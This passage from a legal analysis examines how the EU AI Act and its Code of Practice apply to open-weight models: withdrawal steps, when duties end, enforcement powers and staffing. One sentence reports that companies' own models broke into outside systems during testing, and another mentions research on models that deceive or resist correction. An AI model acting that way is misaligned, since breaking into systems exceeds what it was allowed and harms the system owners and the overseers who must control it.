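| Ask repositories and hosting companies to remove copies | People who want an easy download or a hosted service | Holders of private copies, users of uncooperative sites |
| Warn known users | Customers, registered downloaders, business contacts | Anonymous users |
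| Publish filters and other protective tools | Operators who install them, possible victims | Attackers, except where a target is better defended |
| Change the licence for later versions | Law-abiding users of those versions | Users of the version already published |
| Issue a corrected model | People who update | People who prefer the old model |
| Inform the AI Office | The AI Office, and any authorities it alerts | Hosts and users, unless someone passes the warning on |

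Stopping its own hosting is the only step a provider fully controls, and it can take minutes. The provider should remove the weights but keep the page. Removing the page also removes the documentation, warnings and checksums, and people turn to copies that nobody vouches for. When Runway's page disappeared, the Hugging Face user muhammad-mujtaba-ai advised others to use a different one (*"runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" taken down*). Microsoft set a better example with VibeVoice by keeping the page and replacing the code with an explanation.

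Requests to repositories and hosts depend largely on goodwill, because the provider usually has no legal right to demand removal if the original licence allowed redistribution. Even when two companies disputed the rights to Stable Diffusion 1.5, Hugging Face said in its *Legal issue(s)* discussion thread that it had flagged Runway's repository as disputed and was waiting for a formal legal request before deciding whether to disable it.

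A safety request should therefore explain the danger and include checksums for the files. Compressed or fine-tuned copies will have different checksums, so the provider also has to list the main derivatives by name. Some people who hold copies will agree readily. M-vdBerg, for instance, promises to delete the Mage-Flow copy if a rights holder asks.

The provider should contact all the large platforms at the same time, before announcing anything. In May 2025, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced that it would ban models depicting real people and gave uploaders a short time before removal. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users organised on Discord to archive the models and moved them to Hugging Face.

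Warnings work best with businesses, which have a reason to avoid a dangerous model and can plan to replace it. The provider can write to customers who use its hosted version, anyone who registered to download the weights, and companies that have reported problems. The message should describe what to do, such as disconnecting the model from sensitive systems, without explaining how to exploit the weakness.

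Protective tools are the only step likely to reduce harm from copies that attackers already hold. The Code lists "offering tools for other actors" among its examples of safeguards. A filter published with the model helps only if operators choose to run it, but defenders can use other tools without the attacker's cooperation. If a model has become too good at hacking, its provider could use it to find flaws in common software and report them to the maintainers, as Z.ai did on a large scale with GLM-5.3. The provider could also share rules for detecting malware that calls the model. Comparable tools are harder to find for biological risks, where defences such as vaccines take much longer to prepare than software patches.

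A new licence normally binds only people who obtain the model under it. Someone who received the old version under an open licence such as MIT can generally keep using and sharing it, which is why the Mage-Flow copy could stay online. A provider that plans ahead could include a term in the first licence that requires commercial hosts to remove the model within, say, two days of a safety notice.

A corrected model helps if people have a reason to switch. In December 2025 Microsoft published a smaller, real-time version of VibeVoice. According to a copy of the project page that carries Microsoft's text, this version accepts voice samples only in a pre-processed format to reduce the risk of deepfakes, and users who want custom voices must contact the team. This limits misuse of the new version but does not change the old files. A provider can draw honest users away from the old model by making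 the corrected one better, though the downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 suggest that an old model can stay popular for years.

The provider should notify the AI Office of a withdrawal early, even though the table lists the AI Office last. The Code sets no separate deadline for this, so if the provider follows the ordinary timing of Model Report updates, the AI Office could learn of the withdrawal weeks after the public. Early notice matters most for an open model, since national cybersecurity teams can warn operators the provider doesn't know about.

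A provider could offer the same steps as commitments in a structured dialogue. It would be wise to promise actions, such as writing to every host on a named list by a certain date. If it promised that no copies would remain online, it would almost certainly break that binding commitment.

### Whether a duty to recall is empty for open weights

Critics of open release can argue that a duty to recall published weights is ineffective. Copies survived in all the cases above, the law binds only the provider, and the people most likely to cause severe harm are the least likely to delete a file on request. On this view, providers must address the risk entirely when deciding whether to publish.

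The Act's preamble gives this some support. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 112* says early notice to the Commission is especially important for models that the developer plans to release as open-source, because compliance measures "may be more difficult to implement" after release. This wording assumes that some measures will still be available then.

The opposing view is that a takedown lowers risk by making a model harder to get. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm, and under the Code, one feature that can contribute to a systemic risk is that it grows with the model's reach. Suppose people hold 10,000 copies when the provider acts and would otherwise download 5,000 more each month. Without a takedown, there would be 70,000 copies after a year. If a takedown prevented 80 per cent of the new downloads, there would be 22,000.

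It is unclear whether a takedown can achieve anything like 80 per cent. The popularity of the Dolphin models, which Ollama offers by default, suggests that convenience matters to many users, so making a model harder to get could reduce its use. But a copy of Stable Diffusion was downloaded 2.36 million times after a single replacement page on the same platform kept the model easy to get. Runway apparently removed only its own page, so the case shows what a developer can do alone and is weaker evidence about removals in which the large platforms take part.

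The effect of removing a published model also depends on its size. Stable Diffusion 1.5 runs on an ordinary home computer, but most people can use a model as large as Kimi K3 only through a hosting company, so most casual use could end if a few hosts removed it. A well-funded group could still rent chips and run its own copy.

Whether a takedown is worthwhile depends mostly on whether the harm grows with the number of users. Harm from fraud and routine hacking does, so for those risks a takedown that prevents most new copies is worth the effort. The Code also describes risks that a small number of people can trigger with disproportionate effect. A biological attack is the obvious example, and if one capable group already has the weights, fewer downloads by others will hardly change the danger. A takedown also achieves little if an equally dangerous model is still available, and it harms researchers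 and businesses that use the model properly.

The duty has some effect, but it is a weak safeguard against the worst outcomes, and a provider should give it no weight when deciding whether to publish. Measure 4.2 supports this because it covers risks that will foreseeably become unacceptable soon. A provider that expects better tools or cheaper retraining to take its model past a risk tier within months should not upload the weights in the hope of withdrawing them later.

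### When the duties end

Withdrawing a model ends some duties and leaves others running, because the texts use different end points.

| Duty | End point |
|---|---|
| Post-market monitoring, and evaluators' access to support it (Code) | The model's retirement from the market |
| Six-monthly Model Report updates (Code) | When the model is no longer among the provider's most capable on the market |
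| Risk assessment and mitigation, Article 55 | The end of the model's lifecycle |
| Up-to-date documentation, Article 53 | The end of the model's lifecycle |
| Incident reporting | The end of the model's lifecycle |
| Keeping the model's records (Code) | At least ten years after release |

The Commission counts a model's use as part of its lifecycle, so a signatory that stops monitoring the day it retires a model may satisfy the Code's monitoring measure but not Article 55 as the Commission reads it.

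It is also unclear what retires a model from the market. Take the signatory in the earlier calendar, which published its weights on 1 February 2027, and suppose that it deletes its repository on 3 April 2028. Three kinds of copy remain:

- a hosting company sells access to the model to customers in the EU;
- a hobbyist keeps a free copy on a public repository;
- a hospital runs the model on its own computers.

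The hosting company is still supplying the model commercially in the EU, which counts as making it available on the market. It is not the provider, because it did not develop the model, and it is not a distributor, because the Act defines distributors only for AI systems. It may have duties for any system it builds around the model, but it does not take over the duties for the model itself.

On a narrow reading, the provider retired the model when it stopped supplying it on 3 April. This reading is attractive because the provider knows and controls the date, and third parties cannot prolong its duties. On a wider reading, the model stays on the market as long as anyone supplies it commercially in the EU, so the provider has to keep monitoring it while the hosting company sells access. The glossary does not specify whose supply has to end.

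The wider reading is better supported. Under the Code, signatories should interpret its measures in light of the objective of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. On the narrow reading, a provider could stop monitoring a model that had become too dangerous to offer by deleting the model's page, while thousands of people kept using it.

The hobbyist's copy is harder to classify, because the hobbyist is not acting commercially but the repository is a business. If the hosting company stopped selling access and only this copy remained, the provider could reasonably argue that the model was off the market and that the Code's monitoring measure had ended. The hospital's copy clearly does not count as supply, but it does count as use, so the lifecycle continues and the provider must still report a serious incident at the hospital if it learns of one.

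No provider can prove that the last copy has gone out of use, so on the Commission's reading the lifecycle has no practical end. Under the guidelines, however, measures need only be effective, adequate and proportionate to the risk. In the first year after the deletion, the provider in the example should probably keep checking downloads of the main copies, testing the model when new tools appear, and searching for incidents. By 2035 many public models will probably be more capable than this one, and the provider may only need to keep the reporting address open and respond to reports.

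The AI Office could specify in its guidelines when a provider's duties end, for instance once newer public models exceed the old one in every area of systemic risk and several years have passed without an incident. Until then, a provider that treats deletion as the end of its duties faces a lasting risk of fines, because under the implementing regulation the five-year limitation period for a continuing breach starts only on the day the breach stops.

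## Showing the AI Office that the duties are met

A provider must also show the AI Office that it has met its duties. No harmonised standard exists yet, so it can do this either by following the Code of Practice or by demonstrating "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses. The quoted phrase comes from the July 2026 wording of Article 55(2), as given in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*.

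### Signing the Code or proving compliance another way

The duties are the same either way, but a signatory has less to explain.

| | Signatory | Provider outside the Code |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI Office checks | Whether the provider keeps the Code's commitments | Whether the provider's own measures satisfy the Act |
| Questions to expect | Mostly informal dialogue | More formal requests, in more detail |
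| What the provider has to justify | Its judgements under the Code, such as its risk tiers | Those judgements and the choice of every measure |
| Deadlines | The Code's fixed periods | The Act's general wording, such as "without undue delay" |
| If the Commission sets a fine | It must take the commitments into account | No commitments to count |

The duty to demonstrate compliance requires a provider outside the Code to explain how it complies. The Commission probably still has to prove an infringement before it imposes a fine, because general EU law requires the authority that alleges a breach to prove it. A provider that sent the AI Office too little documentation would therefore not automatically be found to have neglected its risks, but the Commission could treat its failure to demonstrate its means of compliance as an infringement in itself.

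*The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a legal study, finds omissions in the Code that may leave companies that sign and rely on it short of full compliance. The Code has a similar gap on Article 55 for open-weight models, because its security commitment ends when the weights are published, while the Act's cybersecurity duty continues.

According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the Commission can no longer extend the Code to companies that reject it, because the Digital Omnibus deleted its power to give a code general validity. The Code's detailed commitments therefore bind only signatories, but signing makes less difference in practice than this suggests. Mätzler, who sees the AI Office's letters as a representative of providers, writes that the Office expects companies either to have signed the Code or to be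 complying with its three chapters in another way.

Not signing the Code of Practice could still suit an open-weight developer, because it could then design measures that fit a model it does not control. For example, it could replace the six-monthly Model Report update with a new test whenever a major agent program comes out. It would have to explain to the AI Office why this catches new dangers sooner, whereas a signatory can show that it updated its report on time.

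Small firms get limited relief but must still assess their models' risks. Recital 109 calls for simplified ways for them to comply without excessive cost. Under paragraph 5 of Springlex's *Article 56 Codes of practice*, a code's reporting commitments must reflect differences in size and capacity. The recitals of the Code's safety chapter mention possible exemptions from some reporting but do not list any.

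Few small firms will need the relief, because the 10 million chip-hours in the earlier worked example would cost $20 million if a chip rents for two dollars an hour. A start-up with rich investors and few staff could still qualify as small, but it should not expect lower fines. For most breaches of the Act, a small company's fine is limited to the lower of a percentage of turnover and a fixed sum, but this rule does not apply to fines under Article 101, which covers general-purpose models.

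### Which open-weight developers have signed

The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed the Code. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories.

| Developer | Open-weight models | Position on the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral Large 2 and 3 | Signed |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | Signed |
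| Google | Gemma | Signed |
| Microsoft | Phi | Signed |
| xAI | Grok-2 | Signed the Safety and Security chapter only |
| Meta | Llama | Refused in July 2025, still outside in May 2026 |
| Nvidia | Nemotron | No signature known |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai | Qwen, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 | Silent: no signature or public refusal known |

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no Chinese developer, and none is known to have joined since. The list of more than 180 organisations that the Commission published in July 2026 is for a different code, on labelling AI-generated content.

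The Commission's "most" seems to fit closed models better than open ones. Five developers have published weights for models that are definitely or probably above the compute threshold: Meta, xAI, Mistral, Nvidia and Moonshot AI. Only Mistral and xAI have signed the chapter on systemic risk. The alternative route is therefore the usual one for large open-weight models, although lawmakers seem to have written it as a fallback.

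### Whether the Code fits open release

Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced the refusal, mainly arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and that its measures went far beyond the Act. Neither objection was specific to open release, although Meta was then the best-known publisher of open weights.

The complaint that the Code goes beyond the Act has some basis. The Code includes outside evaluators, six-monthly reports and published summaries, none of which Article 55 mentions. Recital 114 mentions independent external testing, but only "as appropriate" and as an alternative to internal testing. Because the Code is voluntary, it may go further than the law, and a company that dislikes it can decline to sign. But the complaint is stronger if the AI Office measures every company against the Code, because a company that refused the extra commitments would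 then have to justify not following them.

Uncertainty is a poor reason to refuse to sign the Code. It leaves open several terms that matter for published weights, such as when one model is "inferior" to another, but a company that doesn't sign has to work from Article 55, which is even vaguer.

Open-source organisations have objected more specifically that rules designed for commercial products are too burdensome for people who publish their work. In July 2023, while the EU institutions were still negotiating the Act, GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and others jointly asked for proportionate requirements that would treat open development differently. Lawmakers granted much of this through the documentation exemption, but refused it for models with systemic risk.

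*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) takes the objection further and argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. This could happen if careful developers stopped publishing weights and users moved to models their developers had not tested. Outside researchers would also lose the models they can examine most freely. The open-source community has also helped developers comply with the rules. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide on Hugging Face's community pages, explains the duties and how to meet them.

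People who want stricter rules point out that nobody can undo a release. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) argues that many benefits of openness do not require publishing the strongest models. Developers can be transparent about a model and give outsiders other forms of access without letting them download it, or they can publish smaller, less capable models.

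The main question is how much people would lose if only the smaller models were open. A small model may well be enough for a clinic that wants to keep patient records on its own computers. A researcher studying how the most capable models deceive or resist correction may need the models themselves, and can use them through a company's interface only with that company's consent. Closing the largest models would therefore hurt fewer people than supporters of open release sometimes imply, but some of those people do safety work that others cannot easily replace.

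The final Code neither gives open-weight models a lighter track nor forbids their release. Supporters of open release can object that it requires providers to monitor use they cannot see. Those who want stricter rules can object that it sets no minimum budget for hostile fine-tuning tests, so a provider could fine-tune its model for only a few hours and present the result as reassuring.

The drafters shortened the text considerably in its last months. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from March 2025, contained two commitments for all providers and 16 more for models with systemic risk. The final version, from July, has twelve, ten of them on systemic risk. Much of the reduction came from merging commitments. Outside assessment, protection for staff who raise concerns and notifications to the AI Office each had their own commitment in the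 March draft, but became measures or appendices under other commitments in the final version. The regime did not become much lighter, and its basic approach to open weights stayed the same.

### Whether the duties demand a result or an effort

Lawyers distinguish a duty to achieve a result, such as a courier's duty to deliver a parcel, from a duty to make an appropriate effort, such as a doctor's usual duty to treat a patient carefully without guaranteeing a cure. If Article 55 required a result, a provider of open weights could break the law whenever someone else's copy contributed to large-scale harm, however carefully the provider had tested the model.

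The verbs in Article 55 suggest both duties to act and duties to achieve a result. Providers must "perform" evaluations and "report" incidents, which are actions they can complete. They must also "ensure" cybersecurity and "mitigate" systemic risks, which sound more like outcomes. But the cybersecurity only has to be "adequate", and mitigating a risk means reducing it, by an amount the article does not specify. The best argument for a duty of result is that the article does not qualify "mitigate" with "appropriate" or "reasonable".

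The recitals qualify these duties. Recital 114 describes them as "aimed at" identifying and mitigating risks. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) summarises the ways to do this as risk-management policies, post-market monitoring, appropriate measures along the model's lifecycle, and cooperation with others in the value chain. Recital 115 requires a provider to report a serious incident that its model causes "despite efforts to identify and prevent risks". This wording makes most sense if a provider that made proper efforts can still have complied when an incident occurs.

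Under Article 101, the Commission can impose a fine only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. This supports the effort reading, but less than it seems to, because the Court of Justice sets a low threshold for fault in data-protection cases. It treats a company as at fault if the company could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules.

A 2023 data-protection judgment about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency is more useful. The Court held that a breach does not by itself show that the agency's security measures were inappropriate, but that the agency has to prove they were appropriate. The parallel is incomplete, because the law in that case expressly required "appropriate" measures and Article 55(1)(b) does not. If the Court applied the same reasoning to Article 55, a serious incident would not by itself prove that the provider had broken it, but the provider would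 need records good enough to defend its decisions.

Proportionality supports the same approach. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) explains that this binding EU principle requires measures to be suitable, necessary and balanced, and that nobody has yet settled how much evaluation effort it justifies. An order to recover every downloaded copy would be unsuitable because the provider cannot carry it out. Requiring a $1 million fine-tuning test from a company that spent $20 million on training is much easier to defend.

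Legal commentary offers arguments more than a settled answer. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* allocates duties by control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Control favours the open-weight provider, which cannot control downloaded copies, but foreseeability and capability count against it, because it can predict that some people will remove the safeguards and it knows the model best. The Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law covers all of Chapter V. According to the Institute for Law & AI, it identifies ambiguous provisions and sets out the strongest arguments on each side, and its contributors state a preference only where they have one.

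Article 55 most likely requires appropriate effort, judged by the risk and by what the provider could do at the time. A developer that retrains its model as an attacker would, finds the results acceptable and publishes the weights has probably complied, even if a criminal group later uses an unforeseen technique to cause serious harm. A developer that skips the test has probably broken the law, even if nobody ever misuses its model.

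Before release, though, the standard is close to a duty of result. A provider that knows the risk is unacceptable can always avoid it by not releasing the weights, so it cannot defend the release by arguing that it did its best. It can cite its lack of control only for what happens after release, and only if it took that loss of control into account beforehand.

Even after release, a provider is excused only from what is impossible. In a 2018 case about Italian tax exemptions that amounted to illegal state aid, the Court held that the Commission should have looked for ways to recover at least part of the money before accepting that recovery was impossible. By analogy, a provider ordered to recall a model would have to pursue the copies it can reach, even if it cannot reach them all.

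### The powers since 2 August 2026

Only the AI Office enforces the model rules (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Christoph compares this favourably with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which 27 national systems have enforced slowly and unevenly.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, and any other information it needs to check compliance. For open-weight models, this power matters most for information missing from the download, such as the number of training tokens, the results of hostile fine-tuning tests and the reasons for accepting the risk.

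Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, either to check compliance when the provider's information was insufficient or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can require access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The AI Office can download an open-weight model, so the provider has little access to refuse. The Commission can still require access to anything the provider has not released, such as a stronger hosted version.

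Besides the withdrawal, recall and other measures discussed in the previous section, Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its duties. When a model is already in circulation, the most effective request would often concern the provider's next model, such as a request to complete a proper fine-tuning test before uploading new weights.

Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with €10 billion in turnover could pay up to €300 million, while a laboratory with €20 million could in theory pay €15 million, three-quarters of its annual revenue. The Commission has to consider the gravity and duration of the breach and keep the fine proportionate, so the small laboratory would be unlikely to pay the maximum.

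The Future of Life Institute lists four grounds for a fine: breaking the relevant provisions of the Act, failing to answer a request properly, ignoring a requested measure, and refusing access for an evaluation. The Institute thinks it highly plausible that the first ground also covers procedural duties, such as notifying the Commission or appointing a representative.

People outside the AI Office can prompt it to act. The scientific panel can send a qualified alert by a simple majority of its members, and the Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* says the panel has 60 independent experts, and announces a whistleblower tool and a channel through which companies that build on a model can report its provider. That channel may work unusually well for open weights, because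 those companies have the model itself and can test whether the documentation is accurate.

### What the AI Office has asked so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* has the fullest account, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. The safety questions covered how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release.

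Virkkunen said that the Commission had not sent the safety request to every provider, because it had already been in close dialogue with some. This fits the Commission's description of technical compliance dialogues as its first tool, with formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. A provider that did not receive the request therefore cannot assume that the AI Office is satisfied or uninterested.

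More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright. According to Virkkunen, these companies had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company then risks a fine for not replying.

No open-weight provider has publicly confirmed receiving a request. The Commission did not name any recipients, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP. Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as recipients but notes that the full list is not public, and those names remain unconfirmed.

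Still, the Commission has probably questioned at least one open-weight developer. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the recipients are in the United States, Europe and Asia. Even developers of fully open-source models must publish a summary of their training content, so the copyright letters could have gone to open-weight developers of any size. There is less reason to assume that any of them received the safety questions.

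An open-weight provider would find the question about monitoring hardest to answer, because it could describe request scanning only on its own hosted service. A credible answer would include which outside sources the provider checks, how often it checks them, which derivatives it has tested and what it changed as a result.

The November questions went to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Uuk, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. These questions followed incidents in which the companies' own models broke into outside systems during testing, so they are weak evidence of how the AI Office would treat misuse of a downloaded copy.

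By late November 2026, the only publicly known uses of the new powers were requests for information. It is early to judge from this how willing the Commission is to enforce the rules. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which the Commission opened its first formal proceedings within months but imposed no fines in the first year.

Some campaigners want the AI Office to move faster. Uuk reports that the AI policy organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain have asked EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where needed. They also want the EU to verify the compute and test results that providers declare. Outsiders can already repeat many of the tests on open-weight models. Verifying compute would help more, because a false figure could keep a model out of the systemic-risk class.

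### Providers with no presence in Europe

A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative for a systemic-risk model. Several law and compliance firms, including Mätzler's firm, Prighter, sell this service.

In practice the representative is a point of contact that keeps documents. The AI Office can address it in addition to the provider or instead of it. The representative does not run the tests or control the weights, so it depends on engineers elsewhere for every substantive answer. Article 101 provides for fines only on providers, so the Commission cannot collect a provider's fine from its representative. The representative's main leverage over the provider is ending the mandate, but this would also leave the AI Office without a contact in the EU.

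If a foreign laboratory released the weights of a systemic-risk model without appointing an EU representative or meeting its other duties, the Commission could fine it up to €15 million, even if it had no revenue. The fine would be hard to collect if the laboratory had no assets in the EU, because EU countries enforce the Commission's fines against assets on their territory and courts elsewhere generally do not enforce a foreign regulator's penalties.

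European privacy authorities have already faced this problem with Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company with no office in the EU. Regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands each fined it between €20 million and €30.5 million. When the Dutch authority announced its fine in 2024, it noted that earlier fines did not seem to have changed the company's conduct.

In 2025, Italy's data protection authority restricted the chatbot of DeepSeek, an open-weight developer, after the company told the authority that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still download DeepSeek's weights. An authority can therefore seriously harm a hosted product without affecting published weights.

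For a developer that only publishes weights and sells nothing in Europe, compliance is close to voluntary. Most leading developers have more reason to comply, because they also sell hosted access or hope to win European business customers, who may avoid a supplier in open conflict with the Commission. Huxiu's commentary advises Chinese developers to build compliance into training and testing now, as a competitive strength, instead of waiting for regulators to force them.

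### Whether the AI Office has enough people

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 people. Christoph describes the unit as small for its mandate and the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller. He cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. *Regulating AI Agents* similarly argues that overseeing AI agents requires deep expertise and costly investment that governments struggle to provide.

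The staff shortage matters more for checking reports than for reading them. If 15 providers each sent two Model Reports a year, the unit would receive 30, which 36 people could probably read with care. Repeating the tests takes much longer, with most evaluations needing 20 business days or more.

Open weights partly ease this burden because university groups and national institutes can test a published model without waiting for the AI Office to negotiate access, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3. These testers cannot check the provider's internal reasoning, its unpublished fine-tuning results or how thoroughly it searches for incidents. The AI Office has to examine those itself, and they make up most of what the provider of an open-weight model still has to prove after release.
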